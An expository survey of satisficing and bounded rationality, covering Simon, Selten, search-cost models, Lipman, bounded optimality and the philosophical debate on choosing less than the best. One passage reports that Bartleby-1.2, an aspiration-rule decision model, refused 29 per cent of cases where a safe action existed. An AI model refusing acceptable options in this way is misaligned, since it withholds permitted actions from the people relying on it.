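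They suggest looking for features that make real cases easy to solve. For example, a problem with n options might take 2ᵏ × n steps, where k is the number of goals that conflict. With 1,000 options and 10 conflicting goals, this is about a million steps, which a computer can do in an instant. With 100 conflicting goals, it would be more than 10³³ steps. The number of conflicting goals therefore matters more here than the number of options. In 2018, van Rooij and other colleagues proved that fitting a set of heuristics to an environment can itself be intractable, so an account of how people choose well with simple rules also has to explain how they acquired suitable ones.

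Simon allowed an agent's aspirations to move as it searches. If the agent lowers its standard after every failure, it will eventually accept something, so it can always finish in a reasonable time, but it may accept an option far below its original standard. Simon wrote in 1955 that a minimum payoff is good enough for practical purposes if the agent can set it "reasonably". To do that, the agent needs some idea of what is attainable.

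### Learning whether the standard is too high

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies what happens when an agent doesn't know what is attainable. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. It gives each action a value:

value = share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level).

It then takes the action with the highest value. Suppose an agent has played slot machine A 80 times, winning 0.6 on average, and slot machine B 20 times, winning 0.7 on average.

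| Aspiration level | Value of A | Value of B | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Stays with A |
| 0.65 | 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | Switches to B and stays |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 | 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 | Switches to B but keeps going back to A |

If the averages stay the same, an agent with the low standard is content with the worse machine, while one with the high standard is never content with either. The more often it plays B, the more B's shortfall counts, until A looks better again. In the long run, it would play A a third of the time and B two thirds. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that an agent never stops exploring when its aspiration level is too high.

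The middle standard works best because it lies between the two averages. Akihiro Tamatsukuri and Tatsuji Takahashi proved that when the standard lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, the agent's total expected loss from choosing worse actions stays below a fixed limit, however long it plays. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that if a method performs reasonably well whatever the rewards are, its total loss must keep growing, though only slowly. The satisficer can do better only because it starts with a standard that contains information about which rewards are attainable. An agent that has to learn a suitable standard loses some of this advantage.

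### Selten's rules for changing several standards

Simon didn't specify which standard an agent should lower when it has several and can't meet them all. The economist Reinhard Selten worked on this problem from 1962, first with Heinz Sauermann, and called the result aspiration adaptation theory. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. The agent has a scale of levels for each goal, and each combination of levels is a point on a grid. An urgency order determines which standard the agent tries to raise first. The retreat variable is the goal whose standard the agent lowers when it can't meet them all.

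Suppose all three jobs are still open to the job seeker who wanted $50,000 and a 25-minute commute, and that the salary standard moves in steps of $5,000 and the commute standard in steps of 10 minutes. If salary is the retreat variable, the person lowers the salary standard to $45,000, and job C passes. If commuting time is the retreat variable, the person relaxes that standard five times, to 75 minutes, and job A passes. In both cases, the person then tries to raise each standard by one step, finds that no job would pass, and stops.

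This is hill-climbing on standards, and each stopping point is a local maximum. One advantage is that if the agent can't raise any single standard, it can't raise several together either, because an option that met several higher standards would also meet each one separately. With standards of $40,000 and 25 minutes, for instance, job B passes, but the person can still raise the salary standard to $45,000 and find job C.

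The agent may nevertheless stop at A or C, depending on its retreat variable. Without an exchange rate between money and time, neither job is the global maximum. Under Selten's theory, the agent can settle on one only if it knows which combinations of standards are attainable. Someone who must answer each offer before seeing the next doesn't know this.

Hegelich and colleagues built these rules into Bartleby-1.2, a small AI model that chooses between actions proposed by other software. The actions may involve conflicting goals, such as restoring a service quickly and keeping it secure. They added a minimum for each goal, below which the standard can't fall. If every proposed action falls below some minimum, the model rejects them all. This is an important change to Simon's account, since he expected falling aspirations to make some option acceptable eventually.

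Bartleby-1.2 made the right decision in 83 per cent of 352 security tests, against 78 per cent for a similar model that received the priorities and minimum levels as text. In a separate set of 200 cases, the other model did better, scoring 85.5 per cent to Bartleby-1.2's 81.5 per cent. Bartleby-1.2 refused all 80 sets of options in which every action was harmful, but so did a simpler model with a refusal option and no aspiration rules. When a safe action was available, Bartleby-1.2 still refused 29 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the simpler model. Minimum standards can prevent an agent from choosing the least bad of several harmful actions, but they can also lead it to reject acceptable options.

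### Satisficing as a step-shaped utility function

Other recent work brings satisficing closer to expected utility theory. If outcomes that meet the standard have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0, an action's expected utility is the probability that its outcome meets the standard. Suppose the standard is $50. An action that is certain to pay $60 has an expected utility of 1, while one that pays $100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise has 0.9. An agent that maximises this utility takes the $60, even though the other action pays $90 on average.

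Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, extend this idea to soft thresholds, where utility rises from near 0 to near 1. They verify their results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One theorem is that a utility function can be close to only one such threshold if the permitted error is less than ½. Otherwise, between two different thresholds, the function would have to be less than ½ away from both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

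Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions, but the definitions can still be odd. Li and colleagues replace the expected value of a soft threshold with the probability of passing plus a correction for the error. In their example, utility never exceeds 0.95, yet the correction alone is 1. The correction is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the total is no longer an expected utility in the ordinary sense.

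Their model also leaves out the search. It ranks options that the agent already has, while Simon's chooser takes the first that is good enough and may never see the rest. In the job example, B and C both have a utility of 1, so the order of the offers and the decision to stop, rather than the utility function, explain why the person took B. Economists often account for the decision to stop by adding the cost of search to the problem and treating the agent as a maximiser under constraints. *Embodied Heuristics* objects that this is not what Simon meant by bounded rationality.

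## The view that satisficing is maximisation with the costs counted

Simon doubted that choosers usually know what further search would cost or bring. When they do know, taking the first good enough offer can be what a maximiser would do. Simon showed this in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where he returned to the homeowner who receives offers one at a time.

### The best price to hold out for

Simon's seller sets an acceptance price for the house each day, takes the day's highest offer if it is above that price, and otherwise waits until the next day. Simon proved that the best acceptance price equals the average amount the seller would get by refusing today and setting the best prices from then on. Accepting an offer is better than waiting exactly when the offer is above that amount.

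The seller can calculate these prices by working backwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day for five days, each is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the fifth day. The fifth offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the best acceptance price on day 4 is $15,000. A seller who refuses on day 3 then has an even chance of selling on day 4, for $17,500 on average, and otherwise expects $15,000. The best price for day 3 is therefore

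½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250.

| Day | Best acceptance price |
|---|---|
| 1 | $17,417 |
| 2 | $16,953 |
| 3 | $16,250 |
| 4 | $15,000 |
| 5 | Any offer |

Every price in the table comes from maximising the expected proceeds, but to an observer this seller looks like a satisficer. The seller takes the first offer that meets a standard, never learns what the later offers would be, and lowers the standard as the search goes on. Simon saw how close the two ideas were. He wrote that a psychologist would draw the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory prices at the aspiration level, and an economist would draw it at the price at which the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling.

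### When each offer costs something

Many searches have no last day, but each new offer takes time or money. Suppose offers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02 to obtain. A searcher holding an offer worth r has to decide whether to pay for another. The next offer beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is therefore (1 − r)²/2. The searcher should continue while this is more than the cost and stop when it is less, so the threshold is where the two are equal:

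(1 − r)²/2 = 0.02, which gives r = 0.8.

This threshold is the reservation price. One offer in five reaches it, so the search takes five offers on average. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average value accepted | Cost of search | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
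| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

Someone who holds out for nearly the best offer loses more by searching than the offer is worth. A searcher who accepts an offer of 0.8 is following the best search strategy, even though it means settling for less than the best offer.

The economist George Stigler made the cost of search a standard part of economics in 1961. In his model, a buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, adding sellers until the expected saving from one more falls below the cost of asking. With the numbers above, the best plan of this kind is to collect six offers and take the highest, which nets about 0.74. Using a reservation price does better because a searcher who gets a good offer early can stop.

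A searcher can sometimes find the best stopping rule without knowing the distribution of offers. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can tell only how each compares with the earlier ones. To maximise the chance of hiring the best one, the employer should reject about the first 37 per cent and then take the next candidate who is better than everyone so far. With 100 candidates, this finds the best one about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a random pick. The employer in effect uses the early candidates to set an aspiration level, but still needs to know how many candidates there are.

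### Payoffs of 1 and 0

Simon's simplest payoffs fit the same pattern. Suppose someone needs a used car that will pass an inspection and has no use for a better one. A car that passes is worth 1 and one that fails is worth 0. With any step-shaped utility function like this, maximising expected utility means maximising the chance of success, so the buyer prefers the car most likely to pass.

That explains how the buyer ranks cars, and adding a cost of search explains when the buyer stops. If examining a car costs c on the same scale, the buyer should keep looking as long as the next car's chance of passing is greater than c. The buyer should take the first car that passes, because no later car can be worth more than 1 and examining one would have some cost, however small. Simon pointed out that a chooser with these payoffs doesn't need to estimate the cost of further search after finding a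 satisfactory option, since more information couldn't improve the choice.

Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, extend the argument from searching to thinking. They imagine a general who needs a battle plan and has two colonels. One can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, while the other can produce a riskier plan in under three hours. If both plans were ready, the general would take the safe one. But the general is choosing between planners, and if time matters enough, the quick colonel is the better choice. Hansson and Mayer conclude that an optimal solution should mean the one the problem-solver most prefers after counting the time and memory used to find it. A route through a city that is found quickly can therefore be optimal even if a shorter one exists.

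The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this idea an "optimally imperfect decision" in 1964. An agent should refine its calculations until the cost of refining them further equals the expected benefit. On this view, Simon's chooser was maximising all along, and the standard theory had only left out the cost of deciding. The view doesn't cover people who accept less than the best for reasons unrelated to cost, and it leaves open whether people actually stop calculating at the optimal point.

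### The same stopping point for different reasons

The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Rationality within Reason* (1992), compares a satisficer with what he calls a subtle optimiser, who counts the cost of search. The optimiser stops when

(chance of finding something better) × (utility of finding it) − (cost of searching further)

falls below zero. The satisficer stops on finding an option that is good enough. Schmidtz's objection is that even if they stop at the same place, they have different reasons and need different information.

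A satisficer and an optimiser can start with the same threshold but respond differently when the cost of searching changes. Suppose a satisficer has a standard of 0.8 and an optimiser has calculated a reservation price of 0.8. If the cost of an offer rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the optimiser's threshold falls at once to 0.6, because (1 − 0.6)²/2 = 0.08. The optimiser then nets 0.6 on average, while a satisficer who keeps the old standard nets 0.9 − 5 × 0.08 = 0.5. Simon's satisficer would eventually lower the standard, but only in response to experience, after the search had begun to seem hard.

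The optimiser also depends on good information. Suppose offers range from 0 to 0.8, but the optimiser believes they range from 0 to 1. It sets a threshold of 0.8, when the correct one is about 0.62, and never stops searching. A satisficer who begins at 0.8 and lowers the standard after every few failures will soon accept something. A more careful optimiser could learn the range from the offers, but it would need a probability for each possible distribution of offers and a much longer calculation.

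Simon drew the same lesson from his appendix. He noted that a seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate the best acceptance price, but needs only the price itself to use it. He described a seller with "a more bumbling kind of rationality", who starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price until an offer is acceptable, without ever calculating a probability.

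An economist can reply that a theory of choice has to predict behaviour and needn't describe thoughts. That reply is stronger when the economist knows the cost of search from something other than the searcher's behaviour. If the cost is unknown, the theory can fit almost anyone. A searcher who always stops at 0.5 is maximising if offers cost 0.125 each, and one who stops at 0.9 is maximising if they cost 0.005. A cost of (1 − r)²/2 per offer makes any threshold r below 1 the best choice. Showing that some cost would justify a person's stopping point is therefore no evidence that the person maximises.

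### Deciding how long to decide

Even an agent that tries to count every cost faces a further difficulty, because working out how long to think also takes time. If the agent counts this time too, it has to decide how much of it to spend, which takes more time, and so on.

Hansson and Mayer illustrate the problem with a program that has to find the best route, counting the time it spends computing. The ideal computation would go straight along the best route and examine nothing else, because examining any other place takes time. But a program that never examined the alternatives couldn't establish that its route was the best, and checking them would make the solution worse than it could have been. An agent might therefore find the best solution, but it can't guarantee that it has.

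The economist Sidney Winter raised the problem for firms in the 1960s and 1970s. To buy the most profitable amount of information, a firm has to know something about the information before buying it, and that knowledge also costs money. Winter suspected that an optimisation that included its own costs would run into the logical problems of self-reference. Elster took up Winter's argument, but Elster's own third condition of rationality, which requires an agent to gather the best amount of evidence, starts the same regress.

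*What is Bounded Rationality?* (Selten, 1999) uses the term in Simon's sense and warns readers not to confuse it with optimisation under cognitive constraints. Selten's version of the regress starts with an agent who has limited time and an unfamiliar problem. At level 1 the agent chooses an action, at level 2 it decides how to spend its time on level 1, at level 3 it decides how to spend its time on level 2, and so on. Hegelich and colleagues write the total time as a sum, which is infinite if there are infinitely many levels and each takes at least some minimum time, however short. Selten concluded that "the activity of optimizing cannot optimize its own procedure".

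The argument depends on each level taking some minimum time. If each level took half as long as the one below it, infinitely many levels would take only twice as long as the first. But a real machine can't carry out an operation in less than some fixed time, so the assumption is reasonable. The argument also assumes that the agent has to finish every level before it acts. An agent can stop at level 2 or 3, but it can't then claim to have chosen that stopping place by optimising.

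This also affects what "rational" means. Most writers after Simon agreed that a rational agent needn't optimise, but still assumed that an agent that optimises is rational. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* questions that assumption too, and the regress is one of its three topics. Someone may solve a problem perfectly without considering whether it was worth solving. For example, a shopper may spend a whole Saturday finding the cheapest light bulb in town when the saving isn't worth the time.

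### How much the higher levels matter

One reply is that the higher levels soon matter too little to bother with. Suppose a perfect plan for a project is worth 100 points, a plan made without thought is worth 68, and each hour of thought halves the shortfall. Each hour also subtracts 5 points from the overall result.

| Hours of thought | Value of the plan | Cost of thought | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
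| 0 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| 1 | 84 | 5 | 79 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 82 |
| 3 | 96 | 15 | 81 |
| 4 | 98 | 20 | 78 |

The best choice is to think for two hours. But an agent that habitually thinks for one hour already nets 79 points, and could gain at most 3 more by choosing its thinking time perfectly. It would lose 5 points by spending even an hour working out that choice. The agent does better to follow its habit, and no higher level of deliberation can improve on that by more than a few points.

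The regress therefore does little harm to an agent with a good habit, which it can acquire by facing similar problems many times and noticing how long it was worth thinking. This reply works well for shopping and chess. It is weaker for the unfamiliar problems Selten had in mind, such as choosing a career, because the agent has had no practice and can't know how much closer more thought would bring it to the best choice. It can borrow a habit from another kind of problem, but whether that habit suits the new one is partly luck.

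This reply also implies that Simon was partly right. The agent's choice of action may be optimal given its habit, but the agent didn't optimise the habit itself and just kept one that had worked well enough.

### Lipman's fixed point

The economist Barton Lipman tried to show that the regress is harmless in principle. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) starts with a question Savage had asked about the bettor and the remote digit of π: could decision theory allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

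In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so in one sense it has all the information, but it doesn't know what the information implies. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both "prime" and "not prime" as possible, even though one is mathematically impossible. Thinking then rules out the impossible answer, as an observation would.

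Suppose the agent considers the two answers equally likely. Each option is then worth $100. The agent also has a third option, which is to test the number before choosing. It would then get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $150, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $50. The agent may be unsure how long the test will take, or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. This creates further options, such as buying a book on algorithms, though the agent may also be unsure whether the book is any good.

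Lipman builds a series of models of this agent. Each model adds the agent's uncertainty about the options in the previous one, and every way the agent could reduce that uncertainty. He asks whether the series ever reaches a fixed point, a model that already contains all the agent's options and all its uncertainty about them.

An ordinary infinite series of models generally leaves out some way of thinking. For example, the agent could investigate a question from the first model, then one from the second, then one from the third, without end. No single model in the series contains that procedure, because each one covers only the levels below it. Lipman therefore continues the series beyond the finite steps, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point, provided there is a limit to how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a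 single computation can draw on. He argues that at the fixed point the theorist has to assume that the agent takes the option it thinks best.

Lipman's proof shows that a theorist can describe a limited agent as an optimiser without contradiction. It doesn't give the agent a way to stop thinking, and Lipman is clear that only the theorist goes through the infinite series. His agent optimises only in the weak sense that it picks whatever looks best to it, however confused its view of the options. A satisficer who takes the first acceptable job because looking further seems pointless is also an optimiser in this sense. The definition rules out too little to settle whether satisficing and maximising are rivals.

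### The best program for the machine

The strongest reply to the regress changes what the agent has to optimise. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards that a designer of intelligent machines might aim for.

| Standard | What has to be the best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, given what the agent has observed | Finding the action takes time |
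| Calculative rationality | The action the agent eventually works out | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | The combination of thinking and action in each decision | Choosing how to think also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | The program that produces the thinking and the actions | Someone has to find the program |

A chess program that searches every line to the end has calculative rationality. Russell and Subramanian remark that it will pick the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under tournament rules, it would run out of time and lose before making a move.

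They define bounded optimality by comparing all the programs that a given machine can run. Let M be the machine, L the set of programs that it can run, and E the environments it might face, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in those environments. The utility function is the designer's and needn't appear anywhere in the program. A bounded-optimal agent runs

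the program l in L for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

Such a program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them can't play chess at all, but at least one must have the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet say which one it is. The computer can run any of these programs, so the standard never requires more than the machine can do.

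This deals with the agent's regress, because the agent doesn't first have to choose the program. Any thinking the agent does, including thinking about how long to think, is part of the running program, so the results already reflect the time it takes. The program with the highest value may be one in which the agent thinks briefly and never considers whether to think longer.

### Sorting the mail

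Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sends letters to the right bins. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable moment, and the machine must then deal with the current one using the best answer it has so far. It has several recognition procedures, and slower ones are more accurate. In a small version, there are three:

| Procedure | Time needed | Chance of reading the code correctly |
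|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds. If the machine runs only C, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it sorts the letter correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs A and then B, it has A's answer from 2 to 7 seconds and B's answer after that. The value of this program is

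0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Running B alone also scores 0.25, and no program does better. The most accurate procedure is therefore a worse choice than one that reads only half the codes correctly. With a known deadline of 7 seconds or more, C would be best, so the best program depends on the environment as well as the machine.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a larger sorter with 40 procedures. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure, with no extra computing power. The sequence was also better when arrival times varied more, because the machine always had a quick answer to fall back on.

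Limits on a machine can even change which kind of behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other in every round. They would do so in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation for nearly the whole game, which leaves both better off than perfectly rational players would be.

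Satisficing has a place in this theory. Russell and Subramanian describe a general-purpose program that runs a short procedure, then a longer one, doubling the time allowed at each stage, and stops when its answer reaches a set aspiration level. They prove that, with a suitable level, this program does at least as well as the best program for any particular cost of time, provided it runs on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor, which is four in the simplest case. The program is a satisficer because it compares its answer with a standard and does not estimate the value of further computation, but the designer has already done the maximising in setting the aspiration level.

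This is the best version of the claim that satisficing is maximising. The agent satisfices at each decision, and "maximising" refers to how good its satisficing rule is compared with the other rules it could have followed.

### From Good to resource rationality

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the cost of thought, from type II rationality, which maximises expected utility after taking that cost into account. Simon similarly described the global problem in 1976 as finding the best decision "net of computational costs". Russell and Subramanian read both men as still seeking the best way to think about each separate decision, which leaves out the computation needed to find that way. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, and Russell and others then defined it as a property of programs.

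The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths brought the idea to the study of the human mind under the name of resource rationality, which they set out most fully in 2020. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their definition. For a brain B in an environment E, the best heuristic is the one, among all those that B can carry out, with the highest expected value of

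(utility of the result) − (cost of the time and resources used).

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, describes it as treating bounded rationality as optimality under constraints rather than as a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) does the same by including the cost of thought in the agent's utility function. It also mentions a use in AI alignment, where a system that serves people has to allow for their limited ability to think choices through. For example, someone may pick a bad insurance policy because they were short of time, not because they wanted it.

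Resource rationality and bounded optimality treat costs differently. In the mail sorter, an example of bounded optimality, nobody has to assign a cost to thinking, because slow thinking has visible effects when the next letter arrives. In a resource-rational model of a person, the researcher has to estimate what a minute of attention is worth. If they choose that number to fit the person's behaviour, the model has the same weakness as the reservation price, because some cost can be found to fit almost any stopping point. The theory is much easier to test when one measured cost has to predict behaviour in several tasks.

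### How hard it is to find the best way of thinking

Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. For the mail sorter, finding it is easy when deadlines are spread evenly. Forty procedures can form about 10¹² sequences in which accuracy increases, but a standard method finds the best one in about 64,000 (40³) steps or fewer. Other patterns of deadlines can be harder. John Binder proved that if a designer can learn the pattern only by asking for one value at a time, any method needs exponentially many questions in the worst case.

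General results are mostly discouraging. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied three basic problems in metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to reason.

| What the agent has to decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| How to divide its thinking time among several separate problems | NP-complete |
| Which of its possible actions to investigate before choosing one | NP-hard, even if each action is very simple to evaluate |
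| Which few investigations to make to find out what situation it is in | PSPACE-hard in general |

An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose solutions are quick to check. The first result is easy to understand if thinking brings benefits only after set amounts of time. A student has ten hours and 50 assignments, each of which earns its marks only after a certain number of hours. The student has to find the set of assignments that fits into ten hours and earns the most marks. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets, so choosing what to think about can be harder than any of the assignments.

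*Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a study of robots, explains that researchers usually approximate the value of a computation because it is too hard to calculate. Deadlines add to the difficulty. The paper cites a proof that even a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard for planners whose possible actions expire while they think, as when someone working out how to reach the airport misses one of the trains.

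*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes one exception, an agent that always knows its situation, wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and can pause to think between actions. If its planning method takes polynomial time, so does deciding when to pause. However, the time is polynomial in the number of possible situations, so the result helps an agent with a few thousand situations but not one with 2³⁰⁰.

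*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) distinguishes between research on how a limited agent should best depart from full rationality and research on what any workable procedure can achieve. Much of the first kind proposes models without proving how hard full rationality is to achieve. The paper's example of the second kind is Modibo Camara's 2022 work on choosing a combination of items from a large menu. A shopper deciding whether to buy each of 30 items faces about a billion combinations, but 30 separate decisions are enough if each item's value doesn't depend on the others. This gives a computational reason for considering each purchase by itself, a habit that economists had often treated as a mistake. The habit also resembles Pollock's assumption that plans are independent until the agent finds evidence that they aren't.

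Although these results don't refute bounded optimality as a standard, they undermine the inference that, because people think under constraints, they probably think in the best way the constraints allow. Van Rooij's objection to theories of simple heuristics therefore applies to resource rationality too, and its defenders have to explain how people came to have such good heuristics.

### Who finds the program

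Sometimes a designer finds a good strategy for the agent. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats the choice of a planning strategy as a decision problem. The situations in this problem are the planner's beliefs, the actions are computations, and each computation has a cost. When the planner stops, it receives the value of the plan that looks best. A computer can solve small problems of this kind and turn the solution into advice, so that people can use a good strategy without having to discover it.

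This moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who also has limited time and must decide how long to look for a better program. But the designer has some advantages. Finding a program may take months, but if the agent then uses it a million times, the search time per decision is tiny. The designer can also use a much faster computer than the agent has.

Even with these advantages, the search is usually local. Calculating the best policy for thinking is generally too hard for problems of realistic size, so researchers often use one-step lookahead. The agent treats each computation as if it were the last and carries it out only if it would be worthwhile by itself.

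One-step lookahead is a form of local maximisation, and it can miss a better plan. Suppose option X is certainly worth 10, while option Y is worth 20 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, so Y has an expected value of 5. Checking a condition costs 1. A single check can't make Y better than X, because even if the condition holds, Y's expected value only rises to 10. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore makes no checks and takes X. An agent that checks the first condition and, if it holds, checks the second will find a quarter of the time that Y is worth 20, which is 10 more than X. This plan adds 2.5 on average, at an average cost of 1.5. The agent does better by making a first check that would be useless alone, just as Elster's investor accepts a loss now for a gain later.

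Evolution and learning avoid the regress because neither has to deliberate about how to proceed. But natural selection climbs to local maxima, and much learning also works by keeping small changes that turn out well. Whether these processes produce the best program depends on the landscape, as it did for the genes of bacteria.

For the simplest satisficer, the net result has a single peak as the threshold varies. With offers between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.02, it rises steadily as the threshold goes up to 0.8 and falls steadily after that. A searcher who tries slightly higher and lower thresholds, and keeps whichever works better, will therefore move towards the reservation price without knowing the distribution of offers or doing any calculation.

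But learning this way is slow, because luck varies so much between searches. The searcher would need to make about 300 searches with a threshold of 0.7 and another 300 with 0.8 to be reasonably sure which was better. A firm that buys supplies every day could do this, but not a family that sells three houses in a lifetime. The family would lose only about 2 per cent by using 0.7, however.

More complicated programs may have many peaks, and then it matters more which kinds of change the searcher considers. If the designer of a mail sorter adjusts only the running time of a single procedure, they will stop at the best single procedure, which was about 7 per cent below the best sequence in Russell and Subramanian's simulation. To do better, the designer has to consider running more than one procedure.

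Russell and Subramanian make a similar complaint about research on satisficing. Theorists had calculated the best aspiration levels for some problems without letting the agent's design vary. Finding the best standard for a satisficer doesn't show that the agent should be a satisficer. For costly search with a known and unchanging distribution of offers, theorists have also shown that no other way of searching does better on average than the threshold rule, but nobody has made that comparison for choosing a career.

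## Choosing less than the best on purpose

When search uses time or other resources, a satisficer who stops early may be following the best available search rule. That explanation fails when the agent already knows of two options that require the same resources and differ only in that one is better. If it can be rational to choose the worse option in that case, satisficing is an alternative to maximising rather than a way of doing it.

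### Slote's case for moderation

The philosopher Michael Slote argued in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that a person can rationally choose an option they know is less than the best available. In one of his examples, an office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator beside the desk holds free snacks, and the worker would enjoy one. The worker isn't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling dinner, but declines the snack because they feel fine without it.

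Slote makes the same claim about someone selling a house. The seller accepts the first good offer, although waiting a few days would cost nothing, carry no risk, and might bring a higher offer. Slote thinks such a seller may simply be "moderate or modest in what he wants or needs".

Slote contrasts this with what he calls the instrumental conception of satisficing. On that conception, seeking less than the best is rational only when maximising is impossible or when satisficing in one matter leads to the best result overall, and neither is true of the office worker.

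Thomas Hurka argues in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014) that the appeal of a principle like Slote's depends on which things are valuable. He finds it very attractive to stop at a fixed level of well-being if the value is subjective, like happiness. He compares this with Nietzsche's view that a society should maximise the excellence of its few most excellent members. That view is at least intelligible, but maximising the happiness of the happiest people has no appeal. If Hurka is right, an example about snacks can't support satisficing about every kind of good.

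### The objection that the better option is better

Philip Pettit criticised Slote's idea in "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984). Consequentialists usually hold that the right act is the one with the best results, but the satisficing version requires only results that are good enough. Suppose one button would save nine people from a fire, and another would save those nine and one more person. If saving nine is good enough, the satisficing version permits pressing the first button. Pettit objects that whatever makes the second result better is also a reason to choose it. The fact that the first result is good enough is no reason to prefer it, because the second is good enough too.

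Schmidtz makes the same point in *Rationality within Reason*. A seller receives two firm offers at once, for $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. Schmidtz suspects that the example of the seller who won't wait a few days seems reasonable only because real sellers who turn down good offers run a risk. Readers' intuitions are formed in a world with that risk, even if Slote stipulates that his seller faces none.

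Slote answers that rational people don't always need a reason for taking one option over another. A woman who grabs a blouse from her wardrobe in the morning can't explain why she took that one, and nobody would call her irrational. Schmidtz agrees that she is rational but disagrees about what the example proves. If she is late for a train, she has a reason not to compare her blouses. That reason doesn't apply to the seller, who has already compared the offers and knows which is better.

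Dreier (2009) argues in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't* that satisficers risk making no sense, because they can't say what is good independently of what an agent should aim at. If calling the snack "better" means that the worker ought to aim at it, then turning it down is a mistake by definition. If "better" means only "preferred", the worker presumably preferred to go without, and so took the best option.

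Slote could say that the snack is better because it would bring more enjoyment. But the worker may also care about something else, such as not being greedy, and going without may be better overall. Ethical satisficing is easier to defend, because a morally better act can leave the agent worse off. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity can admit that giving half would do more good and still have a reason to keep the money, but the office worker has no comparable reason to turn down a free snack.

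### Schmidtz's two levels

Schmidtz thinks satisficing can be rational when options arrive one by one and the agent has to decide when to stop looking. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out. Once the agent has seen every meal, the satisficer's rule is no longer useful because there is no search left to stop.

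Schmidtz explains why anyone would use the satisficer's rule by distinguishing two levels of goal. A person seeks a local optimum when trying to make one part of life, such as a career or a wardrobe, go as well as possible, and a global optimum when trying to do the same for life as a whole. He took the terms from Elster but notes that he uses them differently. Elster's local maximiser can't look beyond the next step, while Schmidtz's may plan a career years ahead and still be local because the plan ignores the rest of life.

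Someone buying a house could spend a year finding the best one and neglect their children, health and work. A person who cares about life as a whole therefore limits the search. They can set a deadline and take the best house found by then, or set a standard and take the first house that meets it. Schmidtz calls satisficing "an alternative to local optimizing as a strategy for pursuing global optima".

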